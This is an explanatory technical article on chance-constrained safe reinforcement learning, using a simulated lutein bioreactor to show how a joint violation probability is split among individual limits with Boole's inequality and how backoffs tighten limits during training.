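# Chance-constrained safe reinforcement learning under model uncertainty: dividing a joint violation probability among individual constraints

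## What is a joint chance constraint on a learned policy?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program improves a control rule by trying actions, receiving a numerical score for the results, and adjusting the rule so that high scores become more frequent. In a physical process, a high score is rarely enough. A reactor may also have to stay below one concentration and above another for as long as it runs, and because cultures and raw materials vary, often no rule can guarantee this. A chance constraint instead requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2021) traces the idea to work on planning with uncertain data that Charnes, Cooper and others began in the 1950s. A chance constraint is joint when one probability covers several conditions at once.

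### A reactor with three limits

*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) studies a simulated reactor in which microalgae produce lutein, a yellow pigment. Operators fill such a reactor once, feed it during the run and harvest at the end. Each run, called a batch, has six control steps in this study.

The state of the reactor at each step is its concentrations of biomass (the algae), nitrate (their nutrient) and lutein. The action sets the nitrate inflow and the light intensity. The policy is the rule that chooses the action from the observed state, and here it is a neural network. At the end of the batch, the reward increases with the lutein produced and decreases slightly with leftover nitrate. Abrupt changes to the settings also reduce the reward at every step.

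The same action in the same state can lead to different next states, because growth rates and other properties of the culture vary. The transition probability p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, uₜ) is the probability that the next state is xₜ₊₁ after action uₜ in state xₜ. States, actions, rewards and transition probabilities make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The probability of a whole run is therefore the probability of its starting state multiplied, for each step, by the probability that the policy picks the action taken and the transition probability to the state that follows.

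Training runs the policy many times, compares the total rewards and adjusts the network's weights to favour the actions that did well. This takes far more runs than a plant could supply. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024) gave each algorithm 50,000 time steps of practice in *PC-Gym*, a collection of simulated chemical processes for testing control algorithms. At six steps a batch, that would be more than 8,000 batches, the early ones run by an untrained policy. The policy is therefore trained on a model, and only the finished version is used on the real process.

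The lutein reactor has three production limits. Biomass, a by-product, may not exceed 2.6 grams per litre. Nitrate may not fall below 150 milligrams per litre, to protect cell growth. (The printed constraint seems to be missing a minus sign, and this reading restores it.) The ratio of lutein to biomass may not exceed 1.67 milligrams per gram. Each limit applies at six steps, so each batch has eighteen checks.

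### Four ways to state the requirement

Suppose the operator will tolerate a broken limit in 5 per cent of batches, the upper end of the range Küçükyavuz and Jiang give as typical. At least four different requirements on the policy could seem to express this tolerance.

The most common constraint in reinforcement learning is a limit on an expected cost. The designer attaches a cost to each undesirable event and caps the average total per run. A Markov decision process with such a cap is called a constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes its popularity to costs adding up over a run as rewards do, which lets algorithms built for rewards handle costs too. However, a policy can meet the cap on average and still far exceed it in some runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the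 example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one run in ten incurs four times that budget.

Capping the average of the limited quantity itself, such as the mean biomass, does not ensure a low probability of violation either. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) remark in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* that, "very loosely speaking", a constraint met only in expectation fails half the time. This is about right when the policy pushes the mean up to the limit and the scatter around it is symmetric. A theorem that holds "with high probability" does not necessarily limit the probability of violation either. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the probability refers to the randomness of the learning procedure,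 and the guarantee is still only a cap on an average.

A second option is to limit the violation probability at each step. Bloor and colleagues write their constrained problem this way, with a separate permitted probability for every limit at every step, which gives the lutein reactor eighteen individual chance constraints. Another option is to limit the probability of breaking one constraint at any time during a run. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use a general version of this, in which each constraint's accumulated cost over the run must stay within its own budget with its own probability. Under the joint limit, the probability that a batch breaks any limit at any step may not exceed 5 per cent.

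A small calculation shows how the four differ. Suppose that a policy fails each of the eighteen checks with probability 0.8 per cent and, for simplicity, that the failures are independent.

| Requirement | Quantity capped | Cap | This policy | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average number of failed checks per batch | 0.2 | 0.144 | Yes |
| Each step | Probability of breaking a given limit at a given step | 5% | 0.8% | Yes |
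| One limit, whole run | Probability of breaking a given limit at any step | 5% | 4.7% | Yes |
| Joint | Probability of breaking any limit at any step | 5% | 13.5% | No |

The last figure is 1 − 0.992¹⁸. More than one batch in eight goes wrong under a policy that looks comfortable step by step.

Assuming independence simplifies the calculation, but the assumption would be false in a real reactor, because a culture that is too dense at step four is probably still too dense at step five. Without it, the share of batches that break a limit could be anywhere from 0.8 per cent, if all the failures fell in the same batches, to 14.4 per cent, if no two failures fell in the same batch. The eighteen separate probabilities are therefore not enough to determine the joint probability.

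Averaging over time hides failures in a similar way. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces chance constraints with a condition on safety averaged over the steps, which, according to the paper, is necessary for safety but not sufficient. If a policy is certain to be safe at five steps and is safe at the sixth with probability 0.8, its average probability of safety is almost 97 per cent, but it still breaks a limit in a fifth of its runs.

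A strict enough limit on expected cost can enforce a joint chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations. This bound is related to Boole's inequality, the usual tool for splitting a joint constraint. Lowering the cap from 0.2 to 0.05 failed checks per batch would therefore enforce the joint limit, but it would also exclude some acceptable policies. For example, a policy that fails all eighteen checks in 1 per cent of batches and none in the rest averages 0.18 failed checks per batch, which exceeds the cap even though 99 per cent of its batches are safe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that, with a suitable choice of cost, an expected-cost constraint can imply the whole-run probability constraint, but the two formulations are not equivalent.

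### The joint constraint as a condition on one number

Write gⱼ(xₜ) for the amount by which the state at step t oversteps limit j, so that zero or a negative value means the limit holds. For the biomass limit, g₁ is the biomass concentration minus 2.6. The joint chance constraint then reads

A joint chance constraint requires a learned policy to keep the state xₜ within all three limits at all six steps with probability at least 1 − α:

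P( gⱼ(xₜ) ≤ 0 for all limits j = 1, 2, 3 and all steps t = 1, …, 6 ) ≥ 1 − α.

Here α is the violation budget, the permitted probability that a run breaks at least one limit. Mowbray and colleagues set it at 0.001, one batch in a thousand. The probability P covers everything that differs from run to run, including the starting concentrations, the variation in the culture and any randomness in the policy's own choices. (Mowbray and colleagues also count the starting state, at t = 0, which no policy can influence.)

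All eighteen conditions hold exactly when the largest of the eighteen values is at most zero. Define that largest value as

X = max gⱼ(xₜ), taken over all limits j and all steps t,

and the joint constraint shrinks to

P(X ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α.

Petsagkourakis and colleagues use the same method. Suppose that in one batch biomass peaks at 2.5, so g₁ never rises above −0.1, the lutein ratio stays well within its limit, and nitrate dips once to 140. In grams per litre, that dip violates the nitrate limit by 0.01. Then X = 0.01 and the batch counts as a violation, even though the other seventeen checks passed. The units chosen for each limit affect the size of X but not its sign, and the constraint uses only the sign.

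This rewriting makes the constraint easy to test by simulation, since one can run many batches, compute X for each, and count how often X is at most zero. It is less helpful for solving the problem analytically. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) cautions that taking the maximum can destroy useful structure in the original constraints. For instance, even if each gⱼ(xₜ) is normally distributed, their maximum generally is not.

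Because only the sign matters, a slight overshoot and a ruined batch count equally against the violation budget. A policy can exploit this. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6. Under the cost-minimising policy, the robot occasionally abandoned the delivery, because failed runs added little cost and the constraint allowed some of them.

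### Why it is hard to satisfy

Computing P(X ≤ 0) exactly means integrating the probability density over all safe runs of the reactor. Three concentrations at six steps give the integral eighteen dimensions, so a grid with only ten points in each would have 10¹⁸ points. Geng and Xie describe multivariate integration as NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. They see random simulation as perhaps the only general method. Simulation avoids the grid, but its estimate has some error, and when the allowed violation probability is as small as 0.001, violations hardly ever occur in the sample.

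The set of acceptable solutions also tends not to be convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it, and optimisation over convex sets is comparatively easy. Küçükyavuz and Jiang give a small planning problem whose acceptable set is not convex. It has two decision variables and two linear inequalities with random right-hand sides, and both inequalities must hold together with probability at least 0.6. Their table of nine scenarios implies that the decision (0.55, 0.35) succeeds with probability 0.66 and the decision (0.50, 0.50) with probability 0.70. The point halfway between them, (0.525, 0.425), succeeds with probability only 0.46, which is below the required 0.6.

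Chance constraints are convex in some special cases, such as a single linear constraint with normally distributed coefficients and a violation probability of at most one half, but not for a nonlinear reactor controlled by a neural network. The loss of convexity matters less for a neural network policy, whose expected reward is already a nonconvex function of its weights, than for small problems with finitely many states. As Lu and Yi recall, these small problems remain linear programs under a limit on expected cost, so standard software can solve them to optimality. With a chance constraint, they are generally no longer linear programs.

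The remaining difficulty is that the best action can depend on past violations. Dynamic programming, the classical method for Markov decision processes, works backwards from the last step to find the best action for each possible state. It assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to the future. Suppose two batches reach step five with identical concentrations, but one broke the nitrate floor at step three. No later action can undo that failure, so further caution with that batch gains nothing under the constraint. The other batch has not failed, so caution can still help. The best actions for the two batches may therefore differ, but ordinary dynamic programming assigns them the same action unless the designer adds a record of past safety to the state.

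Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, observe that the integrals and the nonconvexity are just as much a problem for step-by-step chance constraints, and that only the dependence on history is unique to joint ones. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, add that the policy may have to choose some actions at random. The dependence on history is also a problem for reinforcement learning, because its standard algorithms assume a score that accumulates step by step. According to *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the usual policy-training algorithms therefore cannot be applied to the constraint as it stands.

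### Two kinds of uncertainty, and the Gaussian process

So far we have assumed that the transition probabilities are known. In practice an engineer has to obtain them, which introduces two kinds of uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process itself. For example, one culture grows a little faster than another under the same light, and more experiments would let us estimate this variation more precisely but not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data would reduce. If nobody has run the reactor with strong light and little nitrate, we know little about how it behaves under those conditions, even if that behaviour is regular.

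This kind of ignorance leads to model mismatch, a difference between how the model and the real process behave. Mismatch affects the joint constraint because a probability computed in simulation is a probability under the model. A policy can satisfy P(X ≤ 0) ≥ 0.999 on the model and violate it on the reactor. Training can make this worse, because a search for high reward may well find regions where the model's errors make the policy look better than it is.

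One response is to use a model whose predictions carry a measure of their own uncertainty. A Gaussian process is such a model. It starts from a covariance function, an assumption about how closely the outcomes for two inputs resemble each other, usually more closely the nearer the inputs lie. Given observed outcomes y, it predicts the outcome for a new input as a normal distribution with

mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance = k₀ − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k.

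The vector k holds the covariances between the new input and each observed input, and the matrix K holds the covariances among the observed inputs. σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, I is the identity matrix, and k₀ is the variance before any data arrive. The mean is a weighted sum of past outcomes. The variance falls further below k₀ when the existing data are more informative about the new input.

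Suppose there is a single observation, with prior variance k₀ = 1 and noise variance σ² = 0.01. At a new input near the observed one, with covariance 0.9, the variance falls from 1 to about 0.20. At a distant input, with covariance 0.1, it falls only to 0.99, and the mean is close to its default value of zero.

Mowbray and colleagues built their model of the lutein reactor from 32 simulated batches, with one Gaussian process for each of the three concentrations. Each Gaussian process predicts its concentration one step ahead from the current state and action. The "real process" in their study is also a simulation, a set of differential equations with randomly varying parameters, so they could compare the learned model with the system it was meant to approximate.

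The variance formula does not contain the observed outcomes y, which affect the variance only through the covariance function settings and noise level that the engineer fits to the data. A small variance therefore means that the data contain similar inputs, as judged by the chosen covariance function. A badly chosen function can give small variances around wrong predictions. Mowbray and colleagues chose the standard Matérn 5/2 function after preliminary tests of predictive accuracy.

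## How is a joint violation probability split into individual ones?

The joint constraint caps the share of lutein batches that break at least one limit, but it does not specify which of the eighteen checks may fail or how often. To split it, the designer gives each check, or each group of checks, a permitted failure probability. If these probabilities add up to no more than the violation budget, a policy that stays within each of them also satisfies the joint constraint. This follows from Boole's inequality alone.

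### The derivation

Let Vⱼₜ be the event that a batch breaks limit j at step t, which happens when gⱼ(xₜ) > 0. Every batch either passes all its checks or fails at least one. Passing them all with probability at least 1 − α is therefore the same as failing at least one with probability at most α:

P( at least one Vⱼₜ occurs ) ≤ α.

In the language of sets, "at least one occurs" is the union of the eighteen events, written ⋃Vⱼₜ. Boole's inequality puts a ceiling on its probability:

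P( ⋃Vⱼₜ ) ≤ Σ P( Vⱼₜ ).

To see why, suppose that, out of 100,000 batches, 40 break the biomass limit at some step, 30 break the nitrate limit and 20 break the limit on the lutein ratio. Then at most 90 batches break at least one limit, and the number is lower if some batches break more than one. For example, if the 20 batches that break the ratio limit also break the biomass limit, adding the three counts includes them twice, and the true number is at most 70.

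The designer now chooses a share αⱼₜ for each check, with the shares adding up to at most α, and requires P(Vⱼₜ) ≤ αⱼₜ for every limit and every step. This gives the chain

P( ⋃Vⱼₜ ) ≤ Σ P( Vⱼₜ ) ≤ Σ αⱼₜ ≤ α.

The first inequality is Boole's, the second follows from the individual constraints, and the third holds because of how the designer chose the shares.

The third one is easy to get backwards. Mowbray and colleagues print α ≤ Σιⱼ, where ιⱼ is the share of limit j. This is correct if α is the actual probability of a violation, since it is then Boole's inequality. As a rule for choosing shares, it would be useless because it would allow arbitrarily large shares. The shares they use add up to exactly α, so the error does no harm here.

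The argument holds even when the failures are dependent, as they are in a reactor. Independence would allow only slightly larger shares. For three independent limits and α = 0.001, the largest equal share that keeps the joint violation probability at or below α is 1 − 0.999^(1/3), or about 0.0003334, compared with 0.0003333 from Boole's inequality.

The individual constraints are sufficient but not necessary for the joint one. A policy that breaks all three limits in the same 80 batches out of 100,000 has a joint violation probability of 0.0008, which is within the budget of 0.001. But each limit would need a share of 0.0008, and three such shares add up to 0.0024, so no division of the budget admits this policy. An equal split also excludes a policy that breaks only the biomass limit, in 90 batches out of 100,000, but giving biomass a share of at least 0.0009 would admit it.

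In return for these losses, the designer gets constraints that are much easier to handle. The joint probability involves all the concentrations at all the steps, whereas the probability of failing one check involves the distribution of a single number. *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor* (Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky, 2020) uses a linear system with normal disturbances, so each limited quantity is also normal, and its violation probability follows from its mean and standard deviation. If biomass at one step were normal with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.025, the limit of 2.6 would lie four standard deviations above the mean. The probability of exceeding it would be about 0.00003, which can be calculated without an eighteen-dimensional integral.

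### Where the split comes from

Joint chance constraints are older than this way of handling them. In *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, Miller and Wagner (1965) studied planning problems with linear constraints whose right-hand sides are random, and restricted the joint probability of satisfying them. They found that the resulting constraint is not concave for many probability laws of practical importance, while most methods for solving such problems needed concavity. When the right-hand sides are independent, the joint probability is a product with one factor per constraint, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. *A Class of Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Programming Models with Joint Constraints* recounts that Miller and Wagner showed this case has an equivalent deterministic concave problem. Their sum of separate terms is exact but requires independence,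 whereas Boole's inequality gives only a bound but holds without that assumption.

András Prékopa worked with the joint constraint directly instead of splitting it. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, cite his result that the set of acceptable decisions is convex if the random right-hand sides have a log-concave distribution, which is one whose density has a concave logarithm, such as the normal distribution. The right-hand sides need not be independent. Solving the problem also requires computing the probability efficiently, and Nemirovski and Shapiro note that this is rarely possible in combination with convexity.

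Their own approach replaces a chance constraint with a stricter condition that is convex and easy to check. They build it first for a single constraint, then consider two ways to handle several. One is to take the maximum over the constraints, as in the earlier definition of X, with the same risk of losing useful structure. The other is to write the joint violation as a union of individual violations, bound its probability by the sum of their probabilities, choose positive shares α₁, …, αₘ that add up to at most α, and apply the single-constraint method to each constraint with its share.

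Nemirovski and Shapiro leave open how to choose the shares. They write that it would be "very attractive" to let the optimiser choose them together with the decision, but this destroys the convexity that the method was meant to secure. The simplest remedy is to fix each share at α/m, where m is the number of constraints. The equal split began as a convenience, and they do not claim that it is the best division. They also do not test it, because their numerical example, an investment problem, has only one random constraint.

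The idea appeared in control at about the same time. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, credit it to Nemirovski and Shapiro and to a 2006 paper by Blackmore and others. They criticise both works for fixing every share at the same value, which they consider needlessly cautious.

### Splitting by limit, by step, or by both

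For the lutein reactor, the equal split α/m depends on what the designer counts as one constraint. Three limits at each of six steps give eighteen checks, which the designer can group in several ways before applying Boole's inequality. With α = 0.001, the options are as follows.

| Division of the budget | Shares | Size of each | What each share permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| By limit | 3 | 0.00033 | One batch in 3,000 may break a given limit at any step |
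| By step | 6 | 0.00017 | One batch in 6,000 may break any limit at a given step |
| By limit and step | 18 | 0.000056 | One batch in 18,000 may break a given limit at a given step |

All three versions guarantee that at most one batch in 1,000 violates a limit, but they exclude different policies. A policy that meets the eighteen small shares also meets the three large ones, because six shares of 0.000056 add up to 0.00033. But a policy can meet the three large shares without meeting all eighteen small ones. Suppose, for example, that it violates the biomass limit only at the last step, when the culture is densest, and does so in 30 batches out of 100,000. That rate is within the whole-run share for biomass but more than five times the share for biomass at step six.

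Long violations widen the difference. If biomass crosses its limit at step four and stays above it until harvest, splitting the joint probability by limit counts one violation, while splitting it by limit and step counts three, at steps four, five and six.

Dividing by limit still leaves a joint constraint to evaluate, although it looks like the better choice on this comparison. "Biomass stays below 2.6 at all six steps" puts six conditions under one probability. A method that predicts the mean and spread of biomass at each step cannot evaluate this constraint directly and can only limit the probability of a violation at a single step. The designer therefore has to apply Boole's inequality a second time, dividing the whole-run share of 0.00033 by six, which again gives 0.000056.

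Mowbray and colleagues leave out this second division. They define ιⱼ as the probability of breaking limit j over the whole run and set it to α/3, or 0.00033, but then use the same number to calculate how far to tighten the limit at each step. If every step may use the full 0.00033, Boole's inequality guarantees only that a given limit is broken in at most 0.2 per cent of batches, and that at least one of the three is broken in at most 0.6 per cent, six times the joint violation probability they asked for.

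Their policy does not necessarily break a limit in six batches out of a thousand, because that ceiling is a worst case and the tightening formula they use is itself very cautious. They also adjust the tightening afterwards and estimate the joint probability by simulating whole batches. The evidence that the policy meets the joint constraint has to come from this simulation, because the shares they used do not guarantee it. A designer who relied on the split alone would need the smaller shares.

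### The sum as an expected cost

There is a second way to use the inequality, which requires no shares at all. Let Iₜ equal 1 if the state at step t is outside any of its limits, and 0 otherwise. The average of such a variable is the probability that it equals 1. The sum of the step-wise violation probabilities is therefore the average number of unsafe steps in a run, and the joint constraint holds whenever

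E[ I₁ + I₂ + … + I₆ ] ≤ α.

This is the cap on expected cost from the previous section, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and a budget of α. The bound is unchanged, but most safe reinforcement learning algorithms accept it in this form. The designer also no longer has to decide in advance how much risk to allow at each step, because optimising the policy determines the split. Only the total is limited, so the split can be unequal, with more risk at the steps where it improves the objective most.

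Peng, Mu and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System*, give the same derivation for reinforcement learning and note that many earlier methods rely on it. They tested one of these methods on a simulated car that had to keep a minimum gap to the car in front for 80 steps. When the required safety probability was 90 per cent, the learned policy was safe in 99.72 per cent of runs, but when it was 99.9 per cent, the policy was safe in only 99.43 per cent. The first result looks like the caution expected from Boole's inequality. The inequality cannot explain the second, because it never makes a policy less safe than required, so training must have failed to keep the expected number of violations below the cap α. The derivation guarantees the required safety only if the policy meets that cap, and a learning algorithm may return a policy that does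 not.

Discounting can also break the guarantee. Reinforcement learning often multiplies rewards by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay, and many algorithms discount costs the same way. The general state constraint in Wachi and colleagues' survey includes such a factor, but the inequality that bounds the joint probability does not. Suppose the factor is 0.9, and a policy is unsafe only at step six, in 0.18 per cent of batches. Its discounted cost is 0.0018 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.00096. The policy therefore satisfies a cap of 0.001, even though it breaks a limit almost twice as often as the budget allows.

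### Dynamic programming with a price on violations

*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) turned the additive form into a complete method for finding a policy. The paper applies the method to spacecraft landings and path planning, but it can be applied to any process with known transition probabilities. The method minimises an expected cost, which for the reactor would be the negative of the reward.

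They begin by moving the constraint into the objective. Let cₜ be the ordinary cost at step t, and let λ ≥ 0 be a price for each unsafe step. For a six-step process, the Lagrangian is

E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c₆ ] + λ( E[ I₁ + … + I₆ ] − α ).

The term −λα is the same for every policy, so it plays no part in choosing one. The rest is a sum over steps, in which step t contributes cₜ + λIₜ. For a fixed λ this is an ordinary control problem with a surcharge for unsafe states, and dynamic programming solves it by working backwards:

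J₆(x) = c₆(x) + λI₆(x)

Jₜ(x) = min over actions u of { cₜ(x, u) + λIₜ(x) + E[ Jₜ₊₁(x′) ] }.

Here Jₜ(x) is the lowest expected cost, surcharges included, from state x at step t to the end, and x′ is the random next state. (At step 0 there is no surcharge, because the starting state is given.)

The surcharge also removes the joint constraint's dependence on history, because every further violation adds another λ, whatever happened before. The present state and the step number are then enough to determine the best action. The drawback is that the policy keeps trying to prevent violations in batches that already count as failures under the joint constraint.

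It remains to find the right λ. For each λ they try, Ono and colleagues compute a second quantity backwards, the risk-to-go, under the policy they have just found:

rₜ(x) = Iₜ(x) + E[ rₜ₊₁(x′) ].

At the start of the run, with I₀ = 0, this is the expected number of unsafe steps, which is an upper bound on the probability of failure. Raising λ never increases this expected number. The search can therefore keep two values of λ, a lower one whose policy is too risky and a higher one whose policy meets the cap, and narrow the gap between them. It returns the policy for the higher value, so any remaining error is on the safe side. In the reported simulations, the search typically took 10 to 30 rounds.

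If the policy for λ = 0 already meets the cap, the constraint makes no difference and the search can stop. At the other extreme, the algorithm leaves out the ordinary cost and minimises only the expected number of unsafe steps. If even this minimum exceeds α, the algorithm reports that the problem has no solution. This conclusion holds only for the additive version, since some policy might still satisfy the original joint constraint, for instance by concentrating its violations in a few runs.

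Ono and colleagues checked the bound on a path-planning problem with 50 steps. With a cap of 1 per cent, the risk-to-go was 0.95 per cent, and the policy failed in 0.81 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs. Boole's inequality accounts for the difference between 0.95 and 0.81. The difference between 1 and 0.95 has another cause, which is easier to see in a simulated Mars landing.

In that problem, a lander corrects its course in three stages, each with some random error, and must avoid rocks and steep slopes on a map of real Martian terrain. The quantity to minimize is the distance a rover must then drive to visit a set of scientific targets. With risk capped at 1 per cent, the search gave λ = 725, which penalizes a landing on unsafe ground as much as about 725 metres of extra driving. The lander aims near a target labelled D, the expected drive is 638 metres, and the risk-to-go is 0.99 per cent,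 just under the cap.

With a cap of 0.1 per cent, the best aim moves to target E, where there are fewer obstacles, and the expected drive rises to 645 metres. The risk-to-go drops to 0.016 per cent, so more than four fifths of the allowed risk is unused. No value of λ produces a risk of exactly 0.1 per cent, because the optimal aim switches from D to E as λ passes about 800, and the risk falls from above the cap to far below it. Boole's inequality does not cause this gap, since the risk-to-go is already the sum that the inequality uses.

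The unused budget makes very little difference here. Ono and colleagues also derive a bound on how much worse their policy can be than the best policy under the same additive cap, and here that bound is 67 centimetres of driving.

The method's main limitation is the size of its table. The recursion computes a value for every state at every step, so Ono and colleagues divided the two-kilometre square of terrain into one-metre cells, 2,000 along each side. This gave four million states per step, and a run took about three minutes on average on an ordinary computer of the time. The lutein reactor has three concentrations rather than two coordinates, and dividing each into 2,000 values would give eight billion states per step. Mowbray and colleagues cite this growth and the lack of exact transition probabilities as obstacles to dynamic programming in process control.

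## How is a policy trained to respect the individual limits?

A constraint's share of the violation budget is a probability over many batches, but a training algorithm scores a policy step by step. Process engineers therefore tighten the limit during training by an amount called a backoff. For example, a backoff of 0.085 grams per litre lowers the lutein reactor's biomass limit from 2.6 to 2.515. If the policy keeps the average batch below 2.515, a single batch can rise at least 0.085 above the average before it breaks the real limit.

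The idea of tightening the limits comes from model predictive control, in which a computer uses a model at every step to plan the remaining actions, then carries out only the first. *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* (2019) tightened the limits inside such a planner and adjusted the backoffs by simulating the whole control loop many times. A policy network does no planning while the process runs, so the tightened limits must be applied during training.

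Let x̄ₜ be the mean state at step t. The tightened version of limit j is

gⱼ(x̄ₜ) + bⱼₜ ≤ 0,

where bⱼₜ is the backoff. This condition contains no probability, because the size of the backoff now accounts for the randomness. The backoff has to be large enough that a batch breaks the original limit at step t with probability at most ι, the share that the designer gave to that check.

### Four ways to compute a backoff

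Three of the four methods multiply σ, the standard deviation of gⱼ(xₜ) across batches, by a factor that depends only on ι. They also require gⱼ to be linear in the concentrations, so that its mean equals its value at the mean state. The biomass limit is already linear, and the limit on the lutein ratio becomes linear when written as "lutein minus 1.67 times biomass is at most zero". Mowbray and colleagues suggest replacing any other limit with a linear approximation.

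**Gaussian quantile.** If gⱼ(xₜ) has a normal distribution, it exceeds its mean by z standard deviations with probability 1 − Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Setting this equal to ι gives

b = σ Φ⁻¹(1 − ι).

For a share of 0.001/3, the lutein study's violation budget divided by its three limits, the factor is about 3.4.

This formula is weak because it depends on the far tail, where there are few observations to check it. In *Approximate Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Time Invariant Systems with Heavy-tailed Disturbances*, Priore, Oishi and Petersen (2022) note that engineers often assume normal disturbances for mathematical convenience, although faulty sensors or thrusters, for example, can produce extreme values far more often. They instead use the quantile of a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails, but the engineer then has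 to know how heavy the tails are. If biomass followed a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, it would break the limit with probability 0.0035 under a backoff of 3.4σ, about ten times the allotted share.

**Cantelli's inequality.** The next method assumes only that the mean and variance exist. Let Y be the deviation of gⱼ(xₜ) from its mean, and pick any number u ≥ 0. Whenever Y reaches b, the square (Y + u)² is at least (b + u)². A non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level (Markov's inequality), and the mean of (Y + u)² is σ² + u². Therefore

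P(Y ≥ b) ≤ (σ² + u²) / (b + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ²/b, where it equals σ²/(σ² + b²). Setting this equal to ι and solving for b gives

b = σ √((1 − ι)/ι).

For a share of 0.001/3, the factor is 54.8. It is this large because the inequality covers every distribution with the given mean and variance. In the worst case, which is unlikely in a real culture, biomass is almost exactly at its mean in 2,999 batches out of 3,000 and 54.8 standard deviations above it in the remaining one.

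**The one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality.** Most such cases disappear if the distribution is unimodal, meaning that its density has a single peak. Vysochanskij and Petunin showed in 1980 that, far enough from the centre, the two-sided bound on large deviations shrinks by a factor of 4/9 for unimodal distributions. Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, derived the one-sided version with the same shift by u as above. It is

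P(Y ≥ b) ≤ (4/9) σ²/(σ² + b²), provided that b² ≥ (5/3)σ².

Solving for b gives

b = σ √(4/(9ι) − 1),

which is valid for shares up to one sixth. At 0.001/3 the factor is 36.5.

Unimodality is often easier to defend than normality. Mercadier and Strobel tested the stock returns of 1,748 firms and could not reject unimodality in 96 per cent of cases at the quarterly level, compared with 54 per cent for normality. This result may not carry over to bioreactors, where a culture that either thrives or collapses would give a distribution with two peaks. Priore and Oishi (2023), in *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems*, recommend drawing random samples, plotting the empirical distribution function and checking that it has a single inflection point. They also warn that a change in the control input can change the shape of the distribution. A check made during training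 may therefore not hold after the policy is updated.

Priore and Oishi compared the two inequalities on a simulated satellite that had to dock within five steps, with a joint probability of success of at least 0.85. They split the joint constraint with Boole's inequality. The fuel-based cost was about 20 per cent lower with the Vysochanskij–Petunin version than with the Cantelli version. Both were far more cautious than the task required, since all 100,000 simulated runs succeeded under each.

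**Empirical quantile.** The last method does without a formula for the tail. The engineer simulates many batches under the current policy, records gⱼ(xₜ) in each, and takes the value that only a fraction ι of the batches exceed. The backoff is the distance from the mean path to that value:

b = q̂(1 − ι) − gⱼ(x̄ₜ),

where q̂(1 − ι) is the empirical quantile. The method works for any distribution, and gⱼ need not be linear. It does assume that the simulator reproduces the spread of the real process, and it needs enough runs. For a share of 0.001/3, only one batch in 3,000 should lie beyond the quantile. With 1,000 simulated batches, there is a 72 per cent chance that none of them does, and then even the largest recorded value is too small.

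The table applies the methods to biomass with a standard deviation of 0.025 grams per litre.

| Method | Assumption | Factor for ι = 0.001/3 | Biomass limit in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian quantile | Normal distribution | 3.4 | 2.515 |
| Vysochanskij–Petunin | A single peak, finite variance | 36.5 | 1.69 |
| Cantelli | Finite variance | 54.8 | 1.23 |
| Empirical quantile | Accurate simulator, enough runs | Depends on the runs | Depends on the runs |

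A factor of 54.8 cuts the permitted mean biomass by more than half, although biomass varies by only about 1 per cent from batch to batch. Boole's inequality actually requires a share of 0.001/18 for each of the eighteen separate checks, which raises the Gaussian factor only to about 3.9 but Cantelli's to 134. With Cantelli's factor, the tightened biomass limit would be −0.75 grams per litre, which no culture can meet.

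Mowbray and colleagues use Cantelli's formula but acknowledge that it is known to produce overly cautious policies, so they multiply each backoff by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. A multiplier of 0.062 would reduce the factor of 54.8 to the Gaussian value of 3.4. Any multiplier below 1 loses the guarantee of Cantelli's inequality, so the formula then gives only a starting point, and the engineer needs other evidence that the backoff is large enough.

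### Tightened limits as a penalty

The usual way to bring a tightened limit into training is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the policy oversteps it. In its simplest form, the new reward at each step is

r′ = r − κ Σⱼ max(0, gⱼ(xₜ₊₁) + bⱼ,ₜ₊₁),

where r is the original reward and κ is the penalty weight. The penalty is zero inside the tightened limits and grows in proportion to the overshoot outside them. Because only the reward has changed, any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it.

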